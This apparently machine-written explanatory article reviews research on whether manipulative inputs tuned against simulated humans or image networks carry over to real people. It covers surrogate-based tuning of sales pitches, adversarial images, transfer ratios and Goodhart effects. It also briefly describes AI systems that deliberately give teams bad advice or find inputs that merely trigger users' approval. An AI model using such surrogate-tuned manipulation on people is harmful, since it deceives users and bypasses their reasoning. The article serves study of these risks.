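# Transfer of manipulative inputs from simulated humans to real people

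## What it means for manipulation to carry over from simulated to real people

Manipulation transfers from simulated to real people when an input that someone has adjusted until it sways a computer model of a person also sways a real person. The input may be a message, a schedule of rewards or an explanation. For example, a seller might have a language model (a program that generates text) write several thousand pitches for the same pair of headphones. A second language model plays a panel of customers, each with a short biography, who pick the pitches they like best. The seller then shows only those pitches to real shoppers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models in much this way, on the choices of 20 simulated customers.

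The seller wants to know whether real shoppers buy more after reading the pitches, and how much of the improvement on simulated customers carries over. If some of the winning pitches won because they exaggerate, anyone worried about manipulation will also want to know whether the shoppers come to believe the exaggerations.

### Build, tune, apply

The seller's procedure has three stages. First, someone builds a stand-in, a model used in place of people during the work. (Researchers who study attacks on machine-learning systems call it a surrogate.) The second stage is tuning, which means any search that keeps the versions that score best on the stand-in. Examples include picking the best of many drafts and reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. Finally, the tuned input goes to the target, here real people.

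Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, kept the stages separate. They borrowed a task from a research contest announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. A person chooses between two options 100 times and learns after each choice whether it earned a small reward. A hidden opponent decides where the rewards go. It must place exactly 25 on each option, and it tries to make the person favour one of them.

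Dezfouli and colleagues built their stand-in by training a recurrent neural network, which carries memory from one step to the next, on the choices of 484 people who had played without this opponent. The network takes a history of choices and rewards and outputs the probability of each possible next choice. The researchers then froze it and trained a second program against it, crediting the program each time the network picked the target option. Finally, 157 people recruited online played against the trained program. The network still processed each person's choices as they played, and the program set the next rewards accordingly. A tactic that adjusts to each response is called closed-loop, while a fixed one, such as a sales pitch that every shopper reads in the same wording, is open-loop.

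Tuning manipulative inputs directly on people would be slow and expensive, since a search can take many trials. Dezfouli and colleagues ran theirs for up to 900,000 training steps. An experimenter can also reset a frozen network as often as the search requires, but nobody can return a person to their earlier state after a failed attempt. A shopper who has caught one false claim, for example, reads the next pitch with that in mind. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of persuasion experiments, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) warn of such carry-over whenever one participant sees several messages.

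Because no real person takes part in the tuning, the search will keep an input that exploits a mistake in the simulated person as readily as one that exploits a real human weakness. Both get the same score on the simulated person.

### What human data each stand-in contains

Four kinds of stand-in supply nearly all the evidence, and they rest on very different records of human behaviour.

Image-recognition networks learn from photographs that people have sorted into categories, with no record of anyone being misled by a picture. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) searched for small pixel changes that pushed a set of these networks from one category towards another, such as from dog towards cat, and then asked people to classify the altered pictures. The task is very different from ordinary persuasion,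 but the study is relevant because its design is unusually clean and it shows that a stand-in for people need not have been built as a model of persuasion.

A fitted behavioural model, such as the network of Dezfouli and colleagues, learns from records of people's choices in one task. It captures people's step-by-step reactions to what happened to them, which the other kinds mostly do not. But the records cover only that task and the conditions that arose during data collection.

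Reward models learn from human ratings to predict which output people will approve of, and developers use them to train chatbots. The ratings record judgments of the text, but usually not whether the raters believed it a week later or acted on it. One exception, described by Noels and colleagues, is a reward model that Kong and co-workers trained on whether debtors repaid. Its scores agreed well with experts' ratings of the messages, which is encouraging, although the experts were also judging the text rather than observing its effect on debtors.

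Simulated audiences are language models prompted to respond as particular people would. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ways to create them. A researcher may give the model an age, a gender and an education, or may give it one real person's survey answers and interview transcripts to make a "digital twin". Other researchers train the model further on data from psychology experiments. All of these methods start with a model trained on an enormous body of text, so a simulated audience is based on more human data than any other stand-in, though less of that data concerns the choice being studied.

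Simulated audiences often give reasons for their choices. *MIMESIS* (2026), which uses simulated users to train conversational programs, cautions that such thoughts are interpretations generated by the simulator, not observations of anyone's mental state. Its tests used a panel of nine simulated users, and it states that transfer to human users "remains untested". It also notes that models from different families may share the same biases, so the nine simulators' results should not be counted as independent evidence. Success across several language models shows only that an effect transfers between simulators.

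### Preference, persuasion and manipulation

Studies of transfer count different things as success. Preference is the easiest to collect. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Nobody bought anything, and their answers don't show whether they believed the descriptions. Noels and colleagues classify judgements of how convincing a message is as proxies, because a reader can find a message impressive without changing their opinion.

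Persuasion is a change in what someone believes or chooses. To detect it, a researcher needs either a measurement before the message or a group that did not receive it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used both. Across nine studies, 10,101 participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, talked with a language model or read static information cards, rated the belief again, and then decided whether to commit money in line with it.

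Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, by misrepresenting facts or exploiting biases. Deception is the special case of deliberately causing a false belief. A shift in belief is therefore not enough to show manipulation. They also separate harm in the process (the person's judgement was bypassed) from harm in the outcome (the person ended up with a belief or choice against their own interest). For example, someone can make a bad purchase based on accurate information without having been manipulated. In the strict sense, then, manipulation has transferred only when the tuned input deceives real people, or harms them by exploiting a weakness in how they reason or choose.

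Few experiments meet that standard. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts any change of mind, whatever the cause. They also found that the frequency of manipulative cues in a model's messages did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds, so counting false or pushy sentences in a tuned pitch cannot replace measuring its effect on readers. Akbulut and colleagues also say that inflicting real harm on participants would be ethically indefensible, so experiments use small losses as an indicator of harm.

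The two-option task does contain such a loss. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, entered the same contest with a rule that draws people to one side by rewarding them there in a regular pattern. Participants who split their choices about evenly collected 28 rewards on average, and the others 24.6. Each reward was worth a cent, so the difference is trivial. Participants' own choices also determined their group, so the gap doesn't cleanly estimate how much the pattern reduced anyone's earnings. But the mechanism is the right one, because people did worse the more they followed a regularity that had no value.

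### The transfer ratio

To compare experiments it helps to have a number for how much of an effect survives. The transfer ratio divides the gain on people by the gain on the stand-in:

transfer ratio = (people, tuned − people, baseline) / (stand-in, tuned − stand-in, baseline)

Suppose an ordinary pitch convinces 40% of simulated customers and the tuned pitch convinces 60%. Among real shoppers, the ordinary pitch also convinces 40%, but the tuned pitch convinces 48%. The gain is 20 points in simulation and 8 points among real shoppers, so the ratio of real to simulated gain is 0.4. A ratio of 1 means the whole gain carried over, 0 means none did, and a negative ratio means the tuned pitch convinced fewer real shoppers than the ordinary one.

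The ratio is a convenient description, but it misleads in several ways, one of which is that real and simulated shoppers can have different baselines. If 45% of real shoppers already accept the ordinary pitch, a rise to 48% is a gain of 3 points and the ratio is 0.15. An analyst who mistakenly subtracts the simulated baseline of 40% would still report 0.4. Measuring both baselines doesn't fully solve the problem. If the ordinary pitch convinces 90% of real shoppers and the tuned one convinces 96%, the gain is 6 points, compared with 20 in simulation. The ratio is then only 0.3, even though real acceptance could have risen by at most 10 points. On the log-odds scale, which statisticians use to compare changes near the ends of a range with changes in the middle, the same figures give a ratio of about 1.2.

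The ratio of the real gain to the simulated gain is unreliable when the simulated gain is tiny. If tuning lifts simulated customers from 50% to 51% and real shoppers go from 50% to 54%, the ratio is 4, but that doesn't show that people are four times as susceptible as the simulation. If the simulated gain has a margin of error of two points, the true gain could be zero or negative, and the ratio would then be meaningless. In such cases, researchers should report the two gains separately instead of the ratio.

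A low ratio of real to simulated effect does not by itself show that the tuning exploited the simulation's mistakes, because a simulation can also overstate effects in general. Hullman and colleagues review two large comparisons, covering 70 survey experiments and 156 studies in psychology and management, in which language models reproduced human effects with moderate to high correlation but overstated their size. If a simulated audience doubled every effect but was otherwise perfect, tuning on it would find the pitch that works best on people, and the ratio would still be 0.5.

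In a real experiment, Dezfouli and colleagues report that their program drew 76.4% of choices to the target option when it played against the network and 70% when it played against people. With a 50% baseline for both, the effect on people was 20/26.4, or about 0.76, of the effect on the network, which is a high ratio. However, the baseline assumes that equal numbers of rewards would split choices evenly, and doesn't come from testing people on an untuned schedule. The researchers also suggest that part of the drop may come from a difference between the people who supplied the training data and those who took the test, rather than from a flaw in the tuning.

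### Three controls

A good ratio shows that some effect carried over to real people. Before attributing that effect to the tuning and to the simulated humans' resemblance to real people, researchers have to rule out more ordinary explanations, mostly by using three controls.

The most basic comparison is with untuned text from the same writer. A comparison with no message measures the writer's full persuasive effect, most of which it could achieve before tuning. Noels and colleagues cite figures from a propaganda experiment by Goldstein and co-workers that show how much the choice of baseline can matter. Without any article, 24.4% of respondents agreed with the thesis. Agreement rose to 43.5% with articles by GPT-3, an early language model, and to 46.4% with articles from the same model under an improved prompt. The improved articles therefore gained 22 percentage points over no article and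 about 3 over the model's ordinary output. Nobody tuned these articles on simulated people, but the same calculation would apply to articles tuned that way.

Another comparison is with text tuned equally hard on an unrelated stand-in. Any hard search tends to change the writing, perhaps making it longer or more emphatic, and such changes might move readers even if the stand-in had nothing to do with them. If pitches tuned on an irrelevant scorer sell just as well as those tuned on simulated customers, simulating customers added nothing in particular. Dezfouli and colleagues made a comparison of this type by testing two programs on a network fitted to people. The program tuned on that network drew 76.4% of the network's choices, while one tuned against Q-learning, a textbook formula for learning from rewards, drew 58.1%. This suggests that most of the gain depended on the right stand-in, but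 the comparison ran entirely in simulation.

*Learning to Lie* (2025) comes closer, because its comparison involved people. It tested two versions of an AI assistant that deliberately gave teams bad advice, one relying on a psychological model of behaviour and the other on a model learned from data. Twelve teams faced the first version and thirteen the second. The data-driven version lowered scores significantly, and by significantly more than the psychological version, whose own effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Both versions relied on models of people, so the study compares a better model with a worse one, and with 25 teams it is a small test.

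Veerabadran and colleagues ran an equivalent control with images by turning the tuned pixel pattern upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped pattern has the same strength and much the same statistics, but it has almost no effect on the networks. People shown a picture briefly chose the wrong category more often with the upright pattern than with the flipped one, by roughly 4 to 9 percentage points. The researchers recognized that the upright pattern might simply cover the parts of the picture that distinguish a dog from a cat, so they ran further experiments in which people compared two altered copies of one picture for as long as they liked, and the bias remained.

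The last control is a simple rule made by hand. If someone who knows some psychology can write an equally effective rule in an afternoon, then the tuning may work and still add no danger. For the two-option task, Shani-Narkiss and colleagues derived a pattern-based rule from three premises about why people like regularity. It drew 69.8% of choices to the target side, about the same as the 70% that Dezfouli and colleagues got from a neural network and a long search. The participants were different and these studies don't report a side-by-side comparison, so either method could be modestly better. The hand-made rule also won a contest that tested its entries on 3,521 people, which makes it a stronger control than a typical first attempt would be. Luck probably explains little of its score, since two nearly identical versions reached 70.4% and 69.2%.

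## The view that what sways the simulation will also sway people

A simulated customer that predicts real customers fairly well must respond to some of the same things they do. A search for inputs that strongly sway the simulation will therefore use some of those things, and the inputs it finds should sway real customers in the same direction, though perhaps less. This is the main reason to expect transfer. The best evidence for it comes from image recognition, where researchers have been computing misleading inputs on one system and testing them on others since about 2013.

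### Why an image that fools one network often fools another

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. To make one from a photograph of a bear, a researcher works out how each pixel affects the model's output, then makes many pixels very slightly lighter or darker, whichever raises the probability of "truck". The model then answers "truck", while a person still sees a bear.

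The calculation requires the network's internal settings, but the altered picture often fools other networks that the researcher has never examined. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, review early findings that altered images also fooled networks with a different design and networks trained on different photographs. Some examples made for a neural network even fooled decision trees, which work quite differently, sorting inputs through a series of simple tests.

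This is odd if adversarial examples exploit accidental flaws. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that two hastily written programs are unlikely to contain the same bug, yet the second network often gives the same wrong answer as the first.

One explanation is shared training data, since many image networks learn from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial examples also carry over between networks trained on different photographs. Ilyas and co-workers proposed a more general explanation in 2019, which the essay summarises. Photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help to tell one category from another. A network trained to sort photographs will tend to learn these patterns, and an adversarial example works by inserting patterns that belong to the wrong category.

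Their main evidence was a training experiment. Suppose someone alters pictures of birds so that a network classifies them as bicycles, then labels the altered pictures "bicycle", and does the reverse with pictures of bicycles. A new network trained only on these pictures classifies unaltered pictures of birds and bicycles well. Every label in the training set looks wrong to a person, so the new network must have learned from the inserted patterns, and ordinary photographs must contain those patterns too.

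If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a tuned input carries real information about the target category, and any system that uses the same information will respond to it. Whether people respond would then depend on how much of that information human vision uses.

### How far a step on the stand-in moves the target

A little geometry shows what partial overlap is worth. Researchers measure a model's error by its loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct answer. The gradient of the loss is the direction of change in the input that raises the loss fastest, and the gradient's length is how steeply the loss rises in that direction. Suppose someone takes a small step of size e along the stand-in's gradient. To a first approximation, the target's loss changes as follows:

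rise in target's loss ≈ e × (length of target's gradient) × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who knew the target's own gradient would step along it, which would make the cosine 1 and give the largest effect possible for a step of that size. The cosine is therefore the fraction of that largest effect that the attacker gets by using the stand-in's gradient instead.

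A cosine of 0.3 means that the stand-in's gradient is about 73 degrees from the target's, but the step still achieves 30% of the best possible effect. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.01 with the target's gradient (one divided by the square root of 10,000), and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. A stand-in that only loosely resembles the target is therefore about 30 times as useful as guessing. This is probably the best argument for taking crude simulations seriously.

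The same step raises the stand-in's loss by e times the length of the stand-in's gradient. On this scale, the transfer ratio is therefore the cosine times the length of the target's gradient, divided by the length of the stand-in's. If people and the network are equally sensitive, a cosine of 0.3 gives a ratio of 0.3. If people are a tenth as sensitive, the ratio falls to 0.03, even though the cosine is unchanged.

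The formula holds only for small steps. A long search can end far from where it started, where the two gradients no longer agree. Nobody can compute a person's gradient, so the cosine between them is only a way of thinking about the problem. Only experiments can show how large the effect on people is.

### Tuning on several stand-ins

Attackers can improve their odds of fooling a new model by tuning on several models at once. Elsayed and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Liu and co-workers that an image that fools five networks is more likely to fool a sixth. This happens because each network's gradient has one component shared with the other networks and one specific to that network. Averaging several gradients largely cancels the specific components and keeps the shared one.

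Suppose the gradients of any two networks have a cosine similarity of 0.3, that this similarity comes entirely from one shared component, and that the target is another network of the same kind. Averaging the gradients of five stand-in networks raises the cosine with the target from 0.3 to about 0.45, and averaging ten raises it to about 0.49. It stays below 0.55 however many networks the attacker adds, because the rest of the target's gradient is unique to the target.

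Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, took averaging much further. They computed changes to 200 photographs on 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of each photograph, and averaged the 2,700 changes for each photograph. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the original photographs correctly. Changes from a single network cut this to 63.3%, and the averaged changes, at the same strength, cut it to 13.2%. The single-network changes were less effective despite the advantage of being computed on one of the four test networks.

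The averaged changes also became recognisable to people. A change computed on one network looks like static, but after averaging, the outline of a shark or a frog appeared. Menn and colleagues showed people the averaged changes without the photographs and asked them to pick the object from a list of 20. They were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The experiment tested whether people could identify a shape, not whether they could be misled, but the result suggests that what many networks have in common is close to what people see.

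Averaging is limited when applied to people because it preserves everything the networks share, including any tendencies that people lack.

### From pixels to words

An attacker can't change text in small steps along a gradient, as they could an image, because a pixel can become 1% brighter but no word is 1% of the way from "good" to "excellent". Language models turn each word into a list of numbers, though, so the attacker can use a gradient on those numbers to estimate roughly which word swaps would help, then check the candidates by running the model. The attacker can also use the headphone seller's method of picking the best of many drafts, which needs no gradient.

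For drafts, the correlation between the stand-in's scores and real readers' responses plays the role of the cosine. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 and both quantities follow a bell curve. The highest-scoring of 100 drafts will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the stand-in and, on average, about 0.75 standard deviations better than a typical draft with real readers. Whether that matters depends on how much the drafts differ in their effect on people. If the standard deviation of that effect is two percentage points, the seller gains about 1.5 points. This estimate assumes that the correlation is as strong among the highest-scoring drafts as among ordinary ones, which people who doubt transfer would dispute.

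Text also has no close equivalent of a change to an image that is too faint to see, which weakens the analogy. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and readers will notice, so a tuned message has to work through what it visibly says.

### Tests on human vision

Elsayed and colleagues were among the first to test whether images altered to mislead neural networks also mislead people. They tuned the changes on ten networks at once, each fitted with a filter that blurred the image roughly as the human eye does away from the centre of gaze. Thirty-eight people then saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and chose between two categories, such as dog and cat. The changes were noticeable on the screen but too small to alter how an unhurried viewer would label the picture.

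In one condition, neither answer was correct. For example, a participant choosing between "cat" and "dog" might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog". People picked the intended category more often than chance in all three pairs of categories, which is hard to explain by blurring or damage to the picture. In another condition, the correct answer was available, and the researchers compared accuracy with the added pattern upright and upside down. Accuracy was lower with the upright pattern in 61 of 91 cases, counting each participant once for every pair of categories they worked on.

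People with unlimited time were generally not fooled. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. Human vision may use feedback between brain areas to correct first impressions, which would make people more robust than the networks. Or unhurried people may be just as vulnerable, but to images that a search on networks without feedback does not find. If so, the networks were an inadequate stand-in for human vision, and a search using a better one might find images that fool unhurried people.

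Veerabadran and colleagues addressed the time limit with new experiments that let people take their time. In one, nearly 400 people saw two altered copies of the same picture, such as an omelette, with one copy pushed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Some trials asked which copy looked more like a cat, and others which looked more like a truck. People's choices for the same pair changed with the question, so they were not simply choosing the less distorted copy. The paper's brief-viewing experiment appears to reuse the data of Elsayed and colleagues, since the participant numbers match exactly for every pair of categories, so the two papers don't count as independent evidence about brief viewing.

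The effect was real but small. With the smallest change, two brightness levels out of 255, people chose as predicted 52% of the time, while a network not used in the tuning did so 85.3% of the time. With 50% as the baseline for both, the transfer ratio is 2/35.3, or about 0.06. Larger changes had larger effects, and the average bias over all sizes was 5 to 7 percentage points. But people made relatively few errors, even with the largest changes, when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them what a single altered picture showed.

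Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, got far stronger effects by switching to adversarially trained networks as the stand-in for people. Adversarial training repeatedly searches for the small input change that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to answer correctly despite it. Small changes can easily overwrite faint patterns, so a network trained this way has to rely on larger features, which are more like the ones people use.

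Gaziv and colleagues showed 119 online participants each picture for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. They limited the total change to each picture to 30 units on a scale where two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130. When they tuned the changes to make the network give any wrong answer, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When they tuned the changes towards a particular wrong animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size tuned on an ordinary network had almost no effect.

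A random change of that size also has no noticeable effect. Each picture consists of 150,528 numbers, so by the earlier reasoning a random direction would typically have a cosine of only about 0.003 with the direction that matters most to the viewer. The tuning used no data on the participants' responses, and it also worked on photographs collected from social media. People typically needed a change about twice as large as a similar network did for the same disruption, so the match was still imperfect.

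These results make it hard to argue that people are immune to inputs tuned on a network. A weak effect with one network is poor evidence that a better one would also fail, since Gaziv and colleagues raised the effect from almost nothing to very large by retraining the same type of network, without copying the anatomy of the brain. Veerabadran and colleagues likewise found that a network design unlike the visual cortex was, if anything, the better guide to human choices. They attribute the overlap to statistical patterns in natural images that people and networks both pick up.

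It is less clear that Gaziv and colleagues' participants were deceived. The effect was much the same at viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds, and many of the altered pictures visibly contain parts of the new animal. If someone paints enough of a cat over a dog, a viewer who reports a cat is not making much of a mistake. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* makes the related point that attacking a truly robust classifier amounts to finding the smallest change in what a picture looks like to people. In a sales pitch, the equivalent would be a draft that scores well because it gives shoppers better reasons to buy. But a pitch can also contain false claims that look exactly like good reasons, such as an invented test result, and a simulation that has learned what persuades people will reward those too.

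The networks in these experiments are old, and larger ones seem to classify images more as people do. When an object's shape and surface texture conflict, people rely far more on shape. In the discussion below *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, one reader cites a test in which people relied on shape 96% of the time and a network with 22 billion parameters did so 87% of the time. The two networks that Veerabadran and colleagues compared relied on shape in 42% and 47% of cases. It seems plausible that images tuned on the larger network would affect people more, but shape scores don't measure transfer.

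### Sentences that raise or lower brain activity

An experiment by Tuckute, Fedorenko and colleagues (2023) comes closer to persuasion because it used language, though it measured brain activity rather than persuasion itself. The researchers scanned people's brains as they took in 1,000 varied sentences. They used GPT, a family of language models, to predict how strongly a sentence would activate the language network, a set of brain areas that process language. They then used this predictor to pick new sentences that should produce unusually high or low activity. According to the EL Gazette, a trade paper for English teachers, they selected two sets of 250 from a collection of 1.8 million. In new people, the chosen sentences strongly raised and lowered activity as predicted.

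The researchers searched over discrete text using a stand-in, and the text they found also worked on people who had contributed nothing to building the stand-in. The difficulty of taking small steps in language therefore does not prevent transfer. But the researchers had fitted the stand-in to the response they wanted to change, an advantage that a prompted audience of simulated customers lacks. Such predictors may improve as language models grow. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that bigger models match brain activity during language more closely.

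The EL Gazette concluded that a language model able to do this can "manipulate and control" a person's response to language. That is true only of the response Tuckute and Fedorenko measured, which was brain activity. A sentence might produce strong activity because it is strange or hard to parse, and a reader can work hard to understand a sentence without believing it.

### Could human judgement have adversarial inputs?

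Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, has argued that the problem should extend from perception to judgement and values. He argues that a human mind resembles a collection of learned components that nobody designed with much foresight. Machine-learning systems of this kind behave sensibly on inputs like those they learned from and unpredictably on others. Human judgement may likewise be reliable only within a fairly small region of possible situations and arguments, and go badly wrong in many cases just outside it. Dai expects those cases to include arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, and options that appeal irresistibly to some part of a person's motivation, as video games now do for some people.

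This can happen without bad intentions. An AI system that sincerely tries to find out what its user most wants might search through so many possibilities that it ends up with one that merely triggers the user's approval. Dai thinks someone who does intend harm has a further advantage, because a system can learn to manipulate people more easily than it can learn to protect them from manipulation. It is easy to check whether a person has accepted a claim, but much harder to specify what separates manipulation from useful information.

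An obvious reply is that people can stop and think. An image network produces its answer in one pass, but a person who feels drawn to a conclusion can examine the reasons, notice that something is off and ask a friend. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in circumstances very different from those in which humans evolved, while image networks fail on pictures almost identical to ones they handle correctly. People have also long had to deal with others trying to persuade them, so they may be better at resisting manipulation than at tasks such as classifying altered photographs.

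Dai accepts part of this. He thinks careful reasoning, with enough time and friendly discussion, may eventually reach correct judgements, and he describes the check between quick intuition and slow reasoning as a real safety mechanism. But the check fails if both are wrong in the same direction, as when someone wants a conclusion to be true and reasons their way to it, or if confidence in one overrides the other. Dai suggests that cults and conspiracy theories already exploit such failures with only human effort, and he expects the check to be less reliable against a stronger search. The results on multiple networks illustrate the concern, because two systems that rely on the same misleading cue give little protection against it, even if they work differently inside.

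Dai's argument is plausible, but it mostly supports the claim that harmful inputs exist, not that a search on a simulated person would find them. He expects human judgement to fail on inputs far outside ordinary experience, but a simulation has the least human data for those inputs, so it may fail on them too, and in different ways. It is easier to see how a search could find familiar weaknesses, such as excessive trust in a confident expert, because those appear throughout the human writing that language models learn from.

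### From a forced choice to a considered belief

The vision experiments mostly measured quick choices between a few labels, which is very different from changing what someone believes after thinking about it. A person asked which of two pictures of omelettes looks more like a cat has no stake in the answer and no evidence to consult, so even a tiny bias can decide the choice. Researchers use the method for that reason, but the same bias might have no effect when a person has actual knowledge to rely on.

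Forced choices can also make people and networks appear to agree. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could often work out which label a network had given to a misleading image. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and between images. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When they controlled for these factors, agreement fell to near chance, even for images that several networks had confidently labelled the same way.

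The later work answers part of this criticism. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people's answers about the same two pictures changed with the question, which is hard to explain as guessing based on colour. A choice among nine animals also leaves less room for lucky agreement than a choice between two. But none of these experiments tested people with prior knowledge, a reason to be careful and time to check. A shopper deciding whether to spend $300 on headphones has all three, and can guard against manipulation by rereading the pitch and looking up a review, which a viewer with a fifth of a second cannot do.

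A small effect could still matter to a seller or a political campaign. If a tuned message changes the decision of one reader in 50, a campaign that reaches a million people changes 20,000 decisions, even though the risk to almost any one reader is small. Veerabadran and colleagues raise a similar concern about altered images, but note that their experiments don't show whether such changes could make a politician look more trustworthy. The 2% would have to come from an experiment on the decision itself, because a two-point shift in which omelette image people say looks more like a cat can't be used to estimate how many would vote or spend differently.

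## The view that tuning mostly exploits the simulation's errors

A search favors pitches that exploit the simulation's mistakes as readily as pitches that appeal to real people. The pitch that beats thousands of others has probably benefited from both mistakes and real appeal, and people who doubt transfer expect the mistakes to account for most of its lead.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research group FAR.AI, makes the same point about AI systems that learn from another model's scores. Training partly rewards these systems for exploiting the scoring model's mistakes, and a scoring model that performs well on average gives little protection against this. The essay describes a program that researchers trained specifically to beat KataGo, a Go-playing program. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo,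 and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. A simulated shopper that judges most pitches correctly may have similar blind spots.

### Why the winning pitch disappoints

A simple model shows how much of the winner's lead to expect in real sales. Write a pitch's score as

S = H + E

where H is its effect on real shoppers and E is the simulation's error. Measure both relative to the average pitch, so that each averages zero. Suppose they are independent and follow bell curves with variances V_H and V_E. The best estimate of H from S is then S times the covariance of H and S, divided by the variance of S. Because the error is independent of H, that covariance is simply V_H, so

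expected H = S × V_H / (V_H + V_E)

The fraction on the right equals ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the score and the real effect, so the expected transfer ratio for the winning pitch is ρ².

Suppose the seller picks the best of 1,000 pitches. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If the real effects of the pitches have a standard deviation of two percentage points, the seller can expect these gains over an average pitch:

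| Correlation | Gain in simulation (points) | Gain with real shoppers (points) | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21.6 | 1.9 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 25% |
| 0.85 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 72% |
| 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 100% |

In this model, a less accurate simulation predicts a larger gain because its errors spread the scores out, so a very large gain in simulation is a reason to doubt the simulation's accuracy.

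When only 25% of the predicted gain carries over to real shoppers, the seller still gains 3.2 points, half of what a perfect simulation would have found. The winning pitch would do worse than an average one only about 3% of the time. If the simulated shoppers also exaggerate every effect, as language models tend to, the share that carries over falls further, but the real gain stays the same.

The correlation may be very low, which would strengthen the doubters' case. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) asked eight language models whether a message would change their mind and found that their answers agreed with people's only slightly more than chance would produce, scoring 0.08 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If the correlation in the formula were 0.18, only 3% of the predicted gain would be real, or about 1.2 points for the best of 1,000 pitches. However, individual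 yes-or-no answers are noisier than the average response to a pitch, so the correlation for averages could be higher.

### When a longer search makes things worse

When the distributions are bell curves, a longer search always helps a little. At a correlation of 0.5, the best of a million pitches would gain about 4.9 points with real shoppers, compared with 3.2 for the best of 1,000. This pattern depends on large errors being extremely rare.

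Now suppose one pitch in 10,000 contains wording that raises its score with the simulated shoppers by 50 points but has no effect on real people. A search through 1,000 pitches will probably include none of these, and the expected real gain is still about 2.9 points. A search through 100,000 pitches will include about ten, and the winner will almost certainly be one of them. The seller is then in effect choosing the best of only about ten pitches, so the expected real gain falls to about 1.5 points, while the simulated gain rises to about 56.

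If a longer search keeps finding larger glitches, the real gain can fall to nothing. A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values, though rare, are much more common than a bell curve implies. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the same sum of true value and independent error in *Catastrophic Goodhart* and proved that if the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values have much thinner tails, items above a very high score are on average no better than a typical item. This is because a very high score then comes far more often from an ordinary item with an enormous error than from an excellent item with a sizeable one. If the errors have thin enough tails and the true value has no upper limit, the true value keeps rising as the search continues.

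*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people start aiming for it. As the score rises, its link to the goal weakens only slowly if the errors follow a bell curve. With errors that follow a power law, a common type of heavy tail, the link can reverse, so that raising the score further does harm.

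It isn't known whether simulated audiences have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues studied reward models, whose scores seemed to have thin tails. For example, one model's scores for 16,000 machine-written texts roughly followed a bell curve. That is reassuring, but a sample of that size would easily miss a flaw that affects one text in a million. A simulated purchase rate can't exceed 100%, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed in the strict mathematical sense, but the 50-point glitch shows that tuning can exploit errors without heavy tails.

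Thin tails are also not enough if the errors depend on the quality of the pitch. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a model judges very good and very bad items perfectly but makes large errors about middling ones. A long search then ends on a middling item, because only those can get an extremely high score. They suspect such a dependence explains why, in a 2023 study by Gao and co-workers, training hard against small reward models eventually lowered the quantity those models were meant to predict.

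*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a worse case, in which the errors tend to be largest for the items with the lowest true value. Maximising the score then minimises the true value, which falls faster when the errors have a thinner tail. A simulation that gave its most inflated scores to incoherent pitches would behave like this, and the transfer ratio could become negative.

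### When tuning leaves the human data behind

So far the simulation has been equally reliable for every pitch the search considers, apart from occasional glitches. But a search that rewrites pitches can also produce ones unlike any that real shoppers have responded to, which is called covariate shift. Suppose that in the human data, pitches with three technical details sold better than pitches with one. A simulation fitted to that data might predict that 40 details would sell better still, even though real shoppers would stop reading.

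Picking the best of 1,000 ordinary pitches favours lucky errors even if every pitch resembles the human data. The seller can correct for this in advance by multiplying the predicted gain by the squared correlation. A second simulation with independent errors would also reveal the problem, because it would be unlikely to overrate the same pitch. Covariate shift is a different problem, in which the new pitches differ from those in the human data, and neither remedy is reliable for it. The correlation came from ordinary pitches and may not hold for the new ones, and a second simulation fitted to the same data may also predict that 40 details are better than three. The seller needs to find out how people respond to the new kind of pitch.

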